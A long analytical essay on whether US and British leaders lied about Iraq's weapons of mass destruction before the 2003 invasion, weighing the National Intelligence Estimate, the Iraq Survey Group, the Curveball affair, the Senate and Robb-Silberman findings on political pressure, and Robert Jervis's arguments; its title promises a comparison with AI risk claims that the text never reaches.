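# Did US and British Officials Lie About Iraq's Weapons? The Scholarly and Official Verdicts, the Evidence Behind Them, and a Comparison With AI Risk Claims

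## What officials claimed about Iraq, and what was found

In March 2003 the United States and Britain, with a few allies, invaded Iraq and overthrew its president, Saddam Hussein. For months their leaders had argued that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was trying to build a nuclear one, and might give such weapons of mass destruction (WMD) to terrorists. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles and no active program to make them. Official inquiries and scholars have disagreed ever since about why the leaders were wrong. Some think they lied, others that they exaggerated a case they believed in, and others that they repeated their intelligence agencies' mistakes in good faith. Accusations that AI researchers and companies exaggerate the dangers of their technology raise a similar question about what a speaker believes, and the Iraq case left unusually full records for working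 out how to answer it.

Iraq had once had chemical and biological weapons. It used poison gas against Iran and its own Kurdish villages in the 1980s, and after it lost the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to disarm under inspection. The government denied until 1995 that it had ever had biological weapons. The inspectors left in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. The historian Prados (2008) points out in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that American intelligence received very little new information during those years.

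### The claims, August 2002 to March 2003

Vice President Dick Cheney gave the first of the major speeches on 26 August 2002, to a veterans' convention in Nashville. He said "there is no doubt that Saddam Hussein now has weapons of mass destruction" and that Saddam was amassing them to use against America and its allies, according to the White House text, *Vice President Speaks at VFW 103rd National Convention* (2002). He was less sure about nuclear weapons. He said many in the administration were convinced that Iraq would get them "fairly soon", but nobody could gauge how soon because intelligence is "an uncertain business". He treated this uncertainty as a reason for more alarm, because analysts before the 1991 war had put Iraq at least five years from a bomb, and it turned out afterwards to have been perhaps one year away. His evidence that Iraq had resumed its nuclear effort included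 testimony from Saddam's son-in-law, who had defected in 1995.

In his *Address to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* on 12 September, President George W. Bush called Iraq "a grave and gathering danger" (Bush, 2002). He said that it "likely maintains stockpiles" of chemical agents, had tried to buy aluminum tubes of a kind used to enrich uranium, and could build a nuclear bomb within a year of getting fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium). Tony Blair's British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September.

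In the *Address to the Nation on Iraq From Cincinnati, Ohio* on 7 October, a few days before Congress voted to authorize war, Bush (2002) said, without the qualifier "likely", that Iraq "possesses and produces chemical and biological weapons". He admitted that nobody knew exactly how close Iraq was to a nuclear weapon, but warned against waiting for a smoking gun "that could come in the form of a mushroom cloud". He also said that Iraq had trained members of al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, to use poisons and deadly gases.

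Most of the figures in President Bush's State of the Union address of 28 January 2003 were for weapons and materials that Iraq had once had, or could have made, and had never accounted for (White House, *Excerpts from the State of the Union regarding Iraq*, 2003). They included material for more than 25,000 liters of anthrax and as much as 500 tons of nerve and mustard agent, and some 30,000 munitions, of which inspectors had recently found 16. A listener could easily take these figures as a list of what Iraq still had. Bush also said that three defectors had described mobile biological weapons laboratories, and that the British government had learned of a recent Iraqi attempt to get uranium from Africa.

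Secretary of State Colin Powell made the fullest case eight days later, on 5 February, using satellite photographs and intercepted phone calls. In *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, Powell (2003) promised "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". His "conservative estimate" was that Iraq held between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent. Citing an Iraqi chemical engineer and three other sources, he said that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for germ weapons. He also described a "sinister nexus" between Iraq and al-Qaeda. He told the Council that experts disagreed about the purpose of the aluminum tubes, then argued that it was nuclear.

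In his *Address to the Nation on Iraq* on 17 March, days before the invasion, Bush (2003) gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave the country. He said the intelligence "leaves no doubt" that Iraq still possessed and was concealing some of the most lethal weapons ever devised.

### The October 2002 Estimate

The American intelligence agencies set out their joint view in a National Intelligence Estimate at the start of October 2002. They wrote it quickly. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report, members of that committee asked for it only in September, and the agencies had never before produced an Estimate devoted to Iraq's WMD. Cheney's speech in Nashville and Bush's at the UN came before the Estimate existed, so they could not have been based on it.

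The National Intelligence Estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002) stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The agencies thought Iraq had resumed making mustard gas and three nerve agents. They admitted having "little specific information" about the chemical stockpile, but thought it "probably" held between 100 and 500 metric tons, much of it added in the past year. They judged that every main part of the biological program was active, that most parts were larger than before the Gulf War, and that Iraq had mobile production units. They thought there was an even chance that the program included smallpox. No agency recorded a dissent on whether Iraq had these weapons.

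The nuclear judgments were weaker and more divided. All agreed that Iraq had no nuclear weapon and not enough material for one. Most agencies believed that it had begun to rebuild its program around the time the inspectors left, and would probably have a bomb by 2007 to 2009. If it got fissile material from abroad, it might need only several months to a year. Three offices disagreed with parts of the document:

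- The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) saw no "compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons program. It thought the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets, and called the reports of uranium-seeking in Africa "highly dubious".
- The Energy Department, whose technical experts knew centrifuges, agreed that the nuclear program was under way but thought the tubes probably had no part in it.
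- Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was building its small drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. Their size pointed to reconnaissance.

The agencies were cautious in their judgments about terrorism. They wrote that Iraq seemed, for the moment, to be stopping short of attacks on the United States for fear of giving Washington a stronger reason for war. They also wrote that Saddam might help al-Qaeda carry out a chemical or biological attack if he was desperate enough, but they had low confidence in any judgment about that.

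### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence commissioned the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. It worked from May 2003 to September 2004 (Duelfer, in *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD*). Its later head, Charles Duelfer, had been deputy chairman of the UN inspection body in the 1990s. His analysts interviewed captured officials at length, including Saddam, and checked their accounts against documents and sites. Many of these prisoners expected to stand trial, so the group had to discount much of what they said.

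In *Regime Strategic Intent* and its companion chapters, the Iraq Survey Group (2004) concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991. It found no sign of a concerted effort to restart it, and the scientists' skills had decayed. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile on its own in 1991, and there were no credible indications that it made chemical munitions afterwards. It had given up its biological program by the end of 1995, and the group found no mobile germ factories. Powell had shown the Security Council photographs of a site at al-Musayyib where, he said, Iraq moved chemical weapons to the field. Analysts had thought the depot there was the most likely of all to hold such weapons, but investigators examined it and concluded that no chemical weapons activity had occurred there.

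A few of the claims were correct. Iraq had built missiles that flew farther than the 150 kilometers the UN allowed, and it had imported at least 380 rocket engines, the number Powell gave. The group did not find the Scud missiles that the agencies believed Iraq was hiding. It did find a small number of old, abandoned chemical shells, and troops kept finding more for years, but these dated from before 1991.

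The group judged, however, that Saddam wanted to get UN sanctions lifted first and rebuild his weapons later, though he had no written plan and no staff assigned to the task. Iraq could probably have produced mustard gas in quantity within three to six months of deciding to. Defenders of the war have cited these findings, which carry some weight, but Cheney, Bush and Powell had claimed that Iraq already had weapons.

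Duelfer told the Senate that in his judgment Iraq had no retained weapons stocks, but that he could not yet say definitively whether it had moved material abroad before the war, RFE/RL reported. His report allowed for a "possibility (though small)" of remaining weapons, wording that Britain's Iraq Inquiry later quoted. No evidence since then has supported that possibility.

### Lies, spin and honest error

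The Survey Group's report is about Iraq and cannot by itself show what anyone in Washington or London believed. Answering that question requires some care in defining terms.

The most useful definition of a lie is in *Why Leaders Lie*, by the political scientist John Mearsheimer. Mearsheimer says a person lies by telling others something he "knows or suspects to be false" so that they will believe it, or by arranging true facts so that listeners draw a conclusion the speaker knows to be false. Iraq's own leaders clearly lied by this definition. In 1991 they decided not to declare their biological weapons program and ordered the evidence erased, and they denied the program for four years.

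Spin means stressing convenient facts and playing down others without stating a falsehood. Bush said in Cincinnati that Iraq could have a bomb in less than a year if it could "produce, buy, or steal" enough enriched uranium. That was close to what the agencies thought would happen if Iraq got the material from abroad. He left out their estimate that Iraq would need until 2007 to 2009 if it had to make its own.

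Concealment is withholding facts that would weaken one's case. In October 2002 the CIA published an unclassified paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, whose opening follows the secret Estimate almost word for word. The secret text begins "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs, but the public paper drops "We judge that". It also omits the reference to the State Department's dissent and the agencies' admission that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programs. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* underlines all the words the public did not see. Secrecy may account for some of the cuts, but it is hard to see how it could justify removing "We judge that".

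An honest error is a false claim by someone who believed it. The claim that Iraq was hiding Scud missiles is probably an example. Analysts could not account for every missile Iraq had once owned, so, according to Prados, they assumed Saddam was hiding the rest.

Cherry-picking means publicly citing the reports that support a policy and leaving out those that do not. The State of the Union address cited the British report about African uranium but omitted the State Department's low opinion of such reports, which had been in the Estimate for almost four months.

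Politicization happens earlier, when intelligence judgments, or the way analysts produce them, are skewed toward what policymakers want. Prados compared a July 2002 draft of the CIA's public paper with the October version and found that every change made the charges stronger, and that the changes closely tracked comments from the Pentagon's policy office. That match suggests the CIA made the changes to please that office, which would be politicization, but it doesn't establish the motive. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) likewise says that the Estimate's shift from earlier assessments "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

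Finally, threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. Bush said in Cincinnati that Iraq could decide "on any given day" to give a chemical or biological weapon to terrorists, while the agencies had described this as a last resort for a desperate Saddam. Threat inflation can be deliberate or unintended, so one can apply the term without knowing what the speaker believed or intended.

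Whether an official lied depends on what he believed when he spoke. Mearsheimer writes that his concern is with "truthfulness, not the truth". Someone who repeats a false report he believes has not lied, but someone who makes up a story has, even if it happens to be correct. The absence of weapons therefore does little to show whether Cheney and Bush lied or trusted a bad estimate, since investigators would have found none in either case. Evidence of what a speaker had read or heard by the day he spoke, or of what he was telling colleagues in private, is more useful.

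Cheney's statement "There is no doubt that Saddam Hussein now has weapons of mass destruction" contains one claim about Iraq and another about the strength of the evidence. He may have sincerely believed the first and known that the second was too strong. Mearsheimer counts the professed certainty as a lie. Much of the disagreement between the verdicts comes from people judging different claims within statements like this one.

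### The inquiries and their mandates

Some of the disagreement arises because the official inquiries had different jobs. Several had no authority to ask whether political leaders had been honest, so their silence on that question is not evidence that the leaders were.

| Inquiry | Reported | Who set it up | What it could examine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hutton (Britain) | January 2004 | Lord Falconer, a minister in Blair's government | The circumstances of the death of David Kelly, a government weapons expert who had spoken to a BBC reporter about the British dossier |
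| Senate Intelligence Committee, first phase | July 2004 | The committee itself | The quality of prewar intelligence on Iraq, and whether anyone pressured analysts; not how officials used the intelligence |
| Butler (Britain) | July 2004 | Blair's government | Intelligence on WMD in general, and on Iraq the differences between what the agencies gathered, what the government used and what the Survey Group found |
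| Robb-Silberman commission | March 2005 | President Bush | How well US agencies collect and analyze intelligence on WMD, including the errors on Iraq; not how policymakers used it |
| Senate Intelligence Committee, second phase | June 2008 | The committee itself | Whether public statements by Bush, Cheney, Powell and others matched the intelligence |
| Chilcot, or the Iraq Inquiry (Britain) | July 2016 | Prime Minister Gordon Brown | British involvement in Iraq from 2001 to 2009, including how the government decided on war |

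The two Senate reports came four years apart for political reasons. The committee approved the second phase in February 2004, but according to Prados, its Republican majority stalled the work for several years. The work resumed only after Democrats won control of Congress and Senator John D. Rockefeller IV became chair.

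## The Senate report of 2004 and the Robb-Silberman commission: analysts erred without being pressured

Two of the American inquiries reached almost the same verdict, nine months apart. They found that the agencies were badly wrong about Iraq's weapons because they had collected little intelligence and reasoned poorly, and that the analysts believed what they wrote. If they were right, this partly clears the politicians too, since a president whose agencies tell him with high confidence that Iraq has chemical weapons has good reason to believe it.

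Senate Intelligence Committee staff interviewed more than 200 people and obtained over 30,000 pages of documents for the *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The report concludes that most of the major judgments in the October 2002 Estimate overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it (Conclusion 1). It also states that the committee found no evidence that administration officials had tried to coerce, influence or pressure analysts into changing their judgments on the weapons (Conclusion 83).

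The Robb-Silberman commission went further in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). It told Bush that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's WMD, but that they had told him what they believed. According to Conclusion 26, the agencies neither made nor changed any judgment because of political pressure to reach a particular answer.

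### How the analysts went wrong

Until 1998 the agencies depended on UN inspectors for much of what they knew, and they made few plans for the inspectors' departure. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that afterwards they had no human source inside Iraq reporting on its weapons programs (Conclusion 6). When staff asked why the CIA had not sent in an officer, an official replied that few officers could survive the scrutiny for long. Analysts made do with satellite photographs, fragments of information about Iraqi purchases, and defectors whom they often could not question.

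Analysts were sure despite thin evidence because they already had good reasons to think that Iraq was hiding weapons. The WMD Commission describes how these reasons built up. When Hussein Kamil, the head of Iraq's weapons programs, defected in 1995, Iraq had to admit that it had made more of the nerve agent VX than it had declared. In June 1998 American tests found traces of VX on fragments of Iraqi warheads, although Iraq denied having put VX into weapons. A month later inspectors found Iraqi air force documents showing that Iraq had used far fewer chemical munitions against Iran than anyone had thought, so more might be left over. Iraqi officials refused to let the inspectors keep the documents.

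All of this concerned weapons from before 1991, but analysts took it as a sign that Iraq was still concealing weapons. Iraq had also destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons without inspectors present, so it could not easily account for them even when it was telling the truth. The Senate Intelligence Committee points out that Iraq used front companies to buy legitimate goods too, because the UN process was slow and often ended in refusal, and because secret deals gave Iraqi managers a chance to take a cut. Analysts had reasoned that Iraq would use front companies to buy equipment only if it wanted the equipment for weapons.

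The committee used the psychologist Irving Janis's term "group think" for what followed (Conclusion 3). Intelligence collectors were told to find out where the weapons were and how many Iraq was making, but never whether it had any. Analysts and collectors assumed that sources who said Iraq had no weapons were lying or ignorant. When inspectors returned in late 2002 and found nothing at a vaccine institute that analysts had identified as a germ weapons plant, many analysts blamed the inspectors' inexperience. The CIA wrote in a memorandum for a senior policymaker, quoted by the WMD Commission, that years of fruitless searches for mobile germ factories "indicate they are well hidden". Under this reasoning, almost nothing Iraq did and no failed search could count as evidence that the weapons didn't exist.

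Analysts reached their judgment on chemical weapons by building one estimate on another. As late as 2001 they had no evidence that Iraq had restarted large-scale production, and they put its stockpile at between 10 and 100 metric tons. Then, from March 2002, satellites photographed trucks moving material in and out of ammunition depots. Some looked like a type of tanker that Iraq had used for chemical weapons in the 1980s. Imagery analysts judged that some of the trucks were possibly carrying chemical munitions. Chemical weapons analysts concluded from the number of these shipments that Iraq was moving large quantities of chemical munitions. They then inferred that Iraq was making the weapons again and had added much of its stockpile in the past year.

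The Senate Intelligence Committee calls this "layering" (Conclusion 4) and faulted the analysts for not carrying the doubt in each step forward to the next. If each of three inferences has a 70 percent chance of being right, given that the one before it is right, the chance that all three are right is only about a third. The analysts also had some reports of renewed production from human sources, but they rated none of these "highly reliable" and only six "moderately reliable". They based the new estimate of 100 to 500 tons largely on what Iraq could have made with materials it had never accounted for.

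### How the doubts got lost

Readers of the Estimate could not see most of this. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agencies had presented their judgments as known facts (Conclusion 2). Haste was partly responsible. According to the WMD Commission, such an Estimate normally takes several months, but the agencies finished this one in three weeks and held a single long meeting to settle their differences.

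The commission also offers an innocent explanation for some of the missing caveats. The White House had asked for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons in May 2002, and officials were already working on it when the Senate asked for a secret Estimate in September. When they tried to make the two texts agree, phrases such as "we assess" dropped out. That may account for part of the difference between the secret Estimate and the CIA's public paper, but the public paper also added wording. In their additional views to the Senate Intelligence Committee report, Rockefeller and two other Democratic senators, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, noted that the public paper's judgment on Iraq's ability to deliver biological weapons included the phrase "including potentially against the US Homeland", which was not in the matching judgment in the secret version. The agencies could not tell the committee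 why.

Senior officials heard even less about disagreements before the Estimate. The agencies had been arguing over the aluminum tubes since spring 2001, but George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, told the committee he learned of the dispute only in September 2002. CIA analysts wrote the President's daily intelligence brief, could leave out other agencies' views, and were not neutral about the tubes. One told Senate staff that the CIA had not invited the Energy Department's experts to its tests of the tubes because "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove." Conclusion 7 criticizes the agency for such conduct.

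The White House refused to show the committee the president's daily briefs, but the WMD Commission assessed them and told Bush that their attention-grabbing headlines and repetition of questionable data had overstated the case. This is some of the best evidence in either report that Bush was sincere, because it suggests that the briefs he regularly read were more alarming than the intelligence behind them. It is less helpful in explaining why he and others left out the dissents after the agencies had set them out in the October 2002 Estimate.

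### Curveball

Almost all the evidence for mobile germ factories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and began passing its reports to the United States in early 2000. It would not let Americans interview him, saying he refused to speak to them. The reports, about 100 of them, went to the human intelligence branch of the Defense Intelligence Agency, where officers did not try to check whether he was reliable. They told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that judging a source was the analysts' job. But the analysts could judge only whether his story was plausible, and it was. He said that Iraq had moved its germ program onto trucks in 1995 to escape the inspectors, and that he had been present at an accident that killed 12 workers.

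Warnings about Curveball appeared from the start. An American official who met him in May 2000 thought he had a hangover, and noticed that he spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. By early 2001 that service was describing him as "out of control" and could not find him. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the path the trucks were supposed to take. CIA analysts dismissed this, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In April 2002 a second foreign intelligence service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what Curveball said, but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.

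In the October 2002 Estimate, analysts attributed the claim about mobile factories to multiple sources and described one of them, Curveball, as "credible". The commission thinks they meant only that his reports were technically plausible, though a lay reader would have thought they meant he was reliable. Two other sources had supplied one report each. The fourth came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report, and analysts used it again. Powell cited all four sources to the Security Council.

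Around the time the agencies were finishing the Estimate, the head of the CIA division that dealt with the foreign service had lunch with one of its representatives and asked for access to Curveball. According to the division chief, the representative said seeing Curveball would be a waste of time, that he had had a nervous breakdown and might be making things up, and that the service would deny all this if anyone asked officially. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it unimportant because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

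In December one of his officers argued against relying on Curveball at a meeting called by an assistant to John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy. She said nobody had vetted him and he had become less forthcoming after securing the right to stay in his new country. An analyst from WINPAC, the CIA's center for analyzing foreign weapons, replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated by another source. The assistant relied on the analyst. He wrote in his summary the next day that the agencies had judged Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review", and put the remaining doubts further down.

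Accounts of the next few weeks conflict. The division chief says that he struck Curveball's material out of a draft of Powell's speech and warned McLaughlin in person that the man might be a fabricator. McLaughlin remembers no such meeting, though two colleagues recall hearing about it from the division chief around then. The division chief also says that he mentioned problems with the reporting to Tenet by telephone the night before the speech, and that Tenet, who was exhausted, answered "yeah, yeah". Tenet says they never discussed the problems. The commission was confident that McLaughlin heard of the doubts in some form, but found that the criticism grew milder as it moved up the agency and when people put it in writing. It found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the doubts.

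Powell and his staff had spent days at the CIA trying to remove weak material from the speech. There is strong evidence that he made an honest error, at least about the mobile factories. It is less clear that everyone at the CIA was honestly mistaken. The day before the speech, a CIA official e-mailed a colleague who was worried about the main source. The three Democratic senators quote his e-mail, which said that "this war's going to happen regardless" of what the source had said, and that those in power probably did not much care whether the source knew what he was talking about. He added that if the colleague honestly had reservations, the two of them owed somebody a sentence or two of warning.

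After the invasion, analysts traveled to Iraq to check the story. They learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret program began there, and that he had been abroad at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports in May. Its investigators suspected that he had lied to get asylum, and found no sign that the Iraqi National Congress had coached him.

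### The evidence that nobody pressured the analysts

Both inquiries relied mainly on asking the analysts. Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked whether anyone had pressured them to change their assessments of Iraq's weapons, and none said yes. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, repeatedly invited complaints in the summer of 2003 and offered to discuss them confidentially. One analyst came forward at a closed hearing, but his complaint was that an under secretary of state had berated him for proposing changes to a speech about Cuban biological weapons and later asked for his removal from his portfolio. Staff followed up several other leads and found nobody who could point to a changed judgment on Iraq.

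Cheney visited the CIA five to eight times between September 2001 and February 2003, and critics suspected that he went to pressure analysts. Those who briefed him told the Senate committee staff that he listened and asked many questions without pushing them toward an answer (Conclusion 84). The WMD Commission heard much the same from analysts. It also quotes the former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, who said that policymakers "never once applied any pressure" for a particular answer on Iraq. His testimony deserves extra weight because his bureau had dissented on the nuclear program and so had more reason than most to complain.

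The CIA also had an ombudsman for politicization, who heard complaints about slanted analysis. The commission cites his inquiry of November 2003, in which no analyst reported changing a judgment under political pressure. But that inquiry was about the CIA's apparent slowness to correct itself after the war, so it is weaker evidence about the 2002 Estimate than the commission's use of it suggests. He had earlier looked into a June 2002 CIA paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda. Of about two dozen people he interviewed, roughly half a dozen mentioned pressure from the administration. When asked, all denied that anyone had pushed them to a conclusion they were uncomfortable with, but he thought most had taken the question to be about pressure from inside the agency.

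Such denials are only weak evidence that there was no pressure, because one would expect mostly denials either way. An analyst who had bent a judgment to please the White House would be confessing to serious misconduct if he admitted it, and he might not even know he had done it. Still, unnamed officials were complaining to reporters at the time, and if many analysts had given way, it would be a little surprising that none of them told the committee in confidence.

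The history of the estimates is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's candor. In 1995 the CIA already believed that Iraq had hidden tens of tons of chemical ingredients and could resume production within weeks, and in 1998 the agencies still thought it had hidden stocks of ingredients and equipment. Pressure from the Bush administration cannot have created these beliefs, because they predated it by years. But the claim that Iraq had restarted production was new in 2002. The new evidence for it, photographs of trucks, was poor, and a wish to agree with the administration could have made it look better to analysts.

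The agencies' work on terrorism also supports the official verdict. In August 2002 two members of the Pentagon's policy staff attended a meeting where analysts were finalizing a paper on Iraq and terrorism, something the analysts had never known policy staff to do. The two objected to the number of caveats and wanted firmer links to al-Qaeda, but the analysts kept their judgments. Rockefeller, Levin and Durbin call the meeting clear evidence of politicization, yet they agree that the analysts "did not buckle". If analysts were giving the administration whatever it wanted, they should have changed their judgments here too. The political scientist Robert Jervis later used such comparisons to test for pressure.

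### Analysts who dissented

The WMD Commission reported that two WINPAC analysts who challenged the consensus after the war had to leave the center. One had investigated in Iraq and argued in late 2003 that Curveball was a fabricator. His office director accused him of "making waves" and being biased, and he told the commission that he was later asked to leave. The other had pressed for a new assessment of Iraq's chemical weapons. The commission concluded that WINPAC had actively discouraged analysts from investigating errors (Conclusion 27).

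The Carnegie Endowment (2005) called the story of the dismissed analysts "most damning" and thought it contradicted the commission's finding on politicization. I doubt the story shows quite that much.

The contradiction is only partial, because both analysts spoke up about a year after the Estimate and it was CIA managers who turned on them. But the first analyst also described managers worrying about how a retreat would look to the agency's leaders and to "downtown", presumably the administration. Other analysts could also see, before the commission's staff interviewed them, what had happened to these two colleagues, which is a reason to trust their answers less.

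The commission admitted that the prewar climate had affected the analysis. WINPAC analysts told it that managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged others. The senior intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia described a "zeitgeist" in which analysts increasingly assumed war was inevitable, though he did not think it had dictated their conclusions. Paul Pillar, who held that post, later made a broader charge of subtle pressure. Slate's *The Big Idea* argued that the commission's own account of the aluminum tubes was enough to show politicization. The commission's finding that analysts were not pressured is hardest to reconcile with its account of the Energy Department, which doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. One of the department's analysts denied any political pressure but said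 that it "did not want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not doing so.

Whether this counts as politicization depends partly on the definition. The commission looked for analysts who had changed a judgment under pressure or skewed one to please policymakers, and found none. That method would not easily detect an analyst who never looks hard at the alternative because he senses that nobody will welcome it. The commission concluded that poor technique, weak management and the ordinary tendency toward consensus explained the failure better than politics did. It had some evidence that the problem was not limited to Iraq. In staff surveys, 17 percent of WINPAC's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones, compared with 23 percent across the CIA's analytic directorate.

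### The Democrats' objection and the replies to it

Rockefeller, Levin and Durbin argued in their additional views that the Senate Intelligence Committee had failed to explain how intense the pressure on analysts was. Cheney, Bush and others had publicly announced their conclusions before the agencies wrote the Estimate, and the senators thought this had pushed analysts to match their certainty. Officials had also repeatedly asked the same questions. Richard Kerr, a former deputy head of the CIA who led an internal review of the intelligence, told *Vanity Fair* that there was "a lot of pressure, no question". The CIA's ombudsman said that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency. Tenet confirmed that some agency officials had complained to him about it, and said he had advised them to stop answering repeated questions when they had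 nothing new to add.

The three senators also thought it no coincidence that the Estimate's errors "all broke in one direction". But a shared assumption that Iraq had weapons would have produced errors in the same direction even without White House pressure. Their evidence about repeated questions is stronger, though much of it concerns al-Qaeda. The head of the CIA's analytic directorate told the staff that her examples of such questioning were about terrorism, not weapons. Kerr remembered many questions on both subjects but said that nobody had changed a judgment because of them.

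Five Republican senators, led by Saxby Chambliss, replied that answering hard questions is part of an analyst's job. They pointed out that some CIA staff had found the agency's first answers on al-Qaeda unsatisfactory, and some analysts told the ombudsman that the questioning had led them to information they had missed. The WMD Commission agreed, writing that policymakers are entitled to question a judgment even when they do so because they dislike it. It advised Bush to push the agencies harder in future, "sometimes to the point of discomfort".

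The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that nobody could judge this advice without knowing whether the White House had caused the failure by pushing too much.

 

The commission could not answer that question because its mandate, like the first phase of the Senate inquiry, excluded what policymakers did with the intelligence. It interviewed several policymakers, but only about how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgments. Neither body could therefore investigate why Cheney had sounded so certain in Nashville, although both could examine why nobody warned Powell about Curveball.

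## Jervis: honest error by the agencies, a possible lie about the reasons for war

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, was under no such restriction and judged both the agencies and the politicians. He thought the agencies had made an honest mistake and that the politicians had also believed Iraq had the weapons. But he thought the administration might have lied about why it wanted the war.

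Jervis's defense of the agencies began as a 2006 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* and became a chapter, subtitled "What Everyone Knows Is Wrong", in *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis 2010). He first believed that White House pressure caused the error. In a July 2010 letter, he wrote that he "would very much like to blame Bush and Cheney" for it, because he thought they had done enormous harm, but that logic and evidence had convinced him he was wrong. His change of mind is mildly reassuring because it went against his politics. But he had led a small team of academics who studied the failure and advised the CIA on remedies, and he admits that this and other consulting may have made him too sympathetic to the agency.

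Jervis interviewed intelligence officials in confidence. He heard hints that managers had transferred some people, but none of the officials blamed their own errors on political pressure. He put little weight on such denials and turned to comparisons. If pressure caused the error, people under less pressure should have been less wrong, and judgments should have shifted when the pressure began. He complained that the official inquiries and most journalists had never made these comparisons.

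The journalist Thomas Powers attacked Jervis's book in The New York Review of Books in May 2010, and he and Jervis argued about it on the letters page that July. Powers thought the White House had wanted a war, needed a justification for it, and pressured the CIA into producing the necessary estimates.

### Foreign intelligence services

Jervis wrote that, as far as anyone can tell, the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war all came to conclusions similar to the CIA's. If Cheney's wishes had produced the belief in Iraqi weapons, those services should have been noticeably more doubtful than the CIA, because French and German analysts had no reason to please him.

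Powers replied that this was wrong about Russia, France, Canada and Germany. He cited Germany's warnings about Curveball, and a 2006 letter to *Foreign Affairs* in which the French ambassador in Washington denied that there had been evidence of a secret weapons program.

Jervis had already conceded part of this in an endnote. He mentions signs of doubt among French and Canadian officials, and says that the Germans and Russians may have doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. The French president, Jacques Chirac, was also skeptical, and told Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, that intelligence services "intoxicate each other". Jervis takes this remark to imply that French intelligence did not differ much from American. Israeli intelligence had a team argue that Saddam had destroyed his weapons, but found the team's case unpersuasive.

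The agreement was therefore looser than Jervis's letter suggests, though Powers's examples do not disprove it. Germany warned about one source, and a service can distrust a source on germ factories while still thinking that Iraq probably has germ weapons. A bigger problem is that the services' judgments were not independent. They could all read the UN inspectors' reports, and the Americans got Curveball's story from the Germans. Their agreement is weak evidence that the belief was well founded, but it is fairly good evidence that analysts could reach it without help from the White House.

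Jervis adds that the other services were perhaps less confident than the American and British ones. That is roughly what one would expect if pressure had made analysts more confident in what they already believed.

### Dissent among the American agencies

Jervis also compared the American agencies. The State and Defense departments make and carry out policy, so their intelligence offices should have been more exposed to political pressure than the CIA. If pressure had been decisive, they should have been the most compliant. But INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, was the most skeptical about the nuclear program, and Air Force intelligence dissented on the drones. The Energy Department dissented on the aluminum tubes, and Jervis knew of no evidence that anyone put political pressure on it in response.

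He saw two possible answers. Powell may have been powerful enough to protect his analysts, even while rejecting their arguments. Or the White House may have concentrated on the CIA because most of the public equates intelligence with it. Powers made an argument similar to the second, saying that the CIA writes the estimates and that what the State and Energy departments think "goes into footnotes and does not matter".

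Fulton Armstrong soon supported him. As national intelligence officer for Latin America, Armstrong had belonged to the council that prepares National Intelligence Estimates. In a letter to The New York Review of Books (2010), he wrote that the officers in charge of the Iraq Estimate had boasted at the council's closed meetings of searching until they found an Energy Department employee who would contradict his own department about the tubes. They were proudest of forcing INR to attach its dissent, in a footnote, to a lesser judgment rather than to the main judgment that Iraq had WMD. One of them smiled as he said that INR could not prove Saddam had no such weapons, and that nobody wanted to be seen defending Saddam anyway. When Armstrong read the finished Estimate and complained about the thin evidence, one of the officers shouted back that even the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*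 agreed with them.

Armstrong heard these remarks himself, and they are some of the best testimony that the people running the Estimate wanted a particular answer, but they do not show that those people thought the answer was false. Even an officer who was certain that Iraq had weapons might have enjoyed outmaneuvering a doubter, and the remark about the newspapers sounds more like overconfidence than cynicism. Armstrong worked on another part of the world and did not help draft the Estimate. The Energy Department's dissent also stayed in the final text, despite the search for a cooperative employee there.

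Powers went further than Armstrong and inferred that Powell himself must have told INR to back down. He gave no evidence for this, and it fits badly with what INR's former head told the WMD Commission, which was that policymakers had applied no pressure over Iraq.

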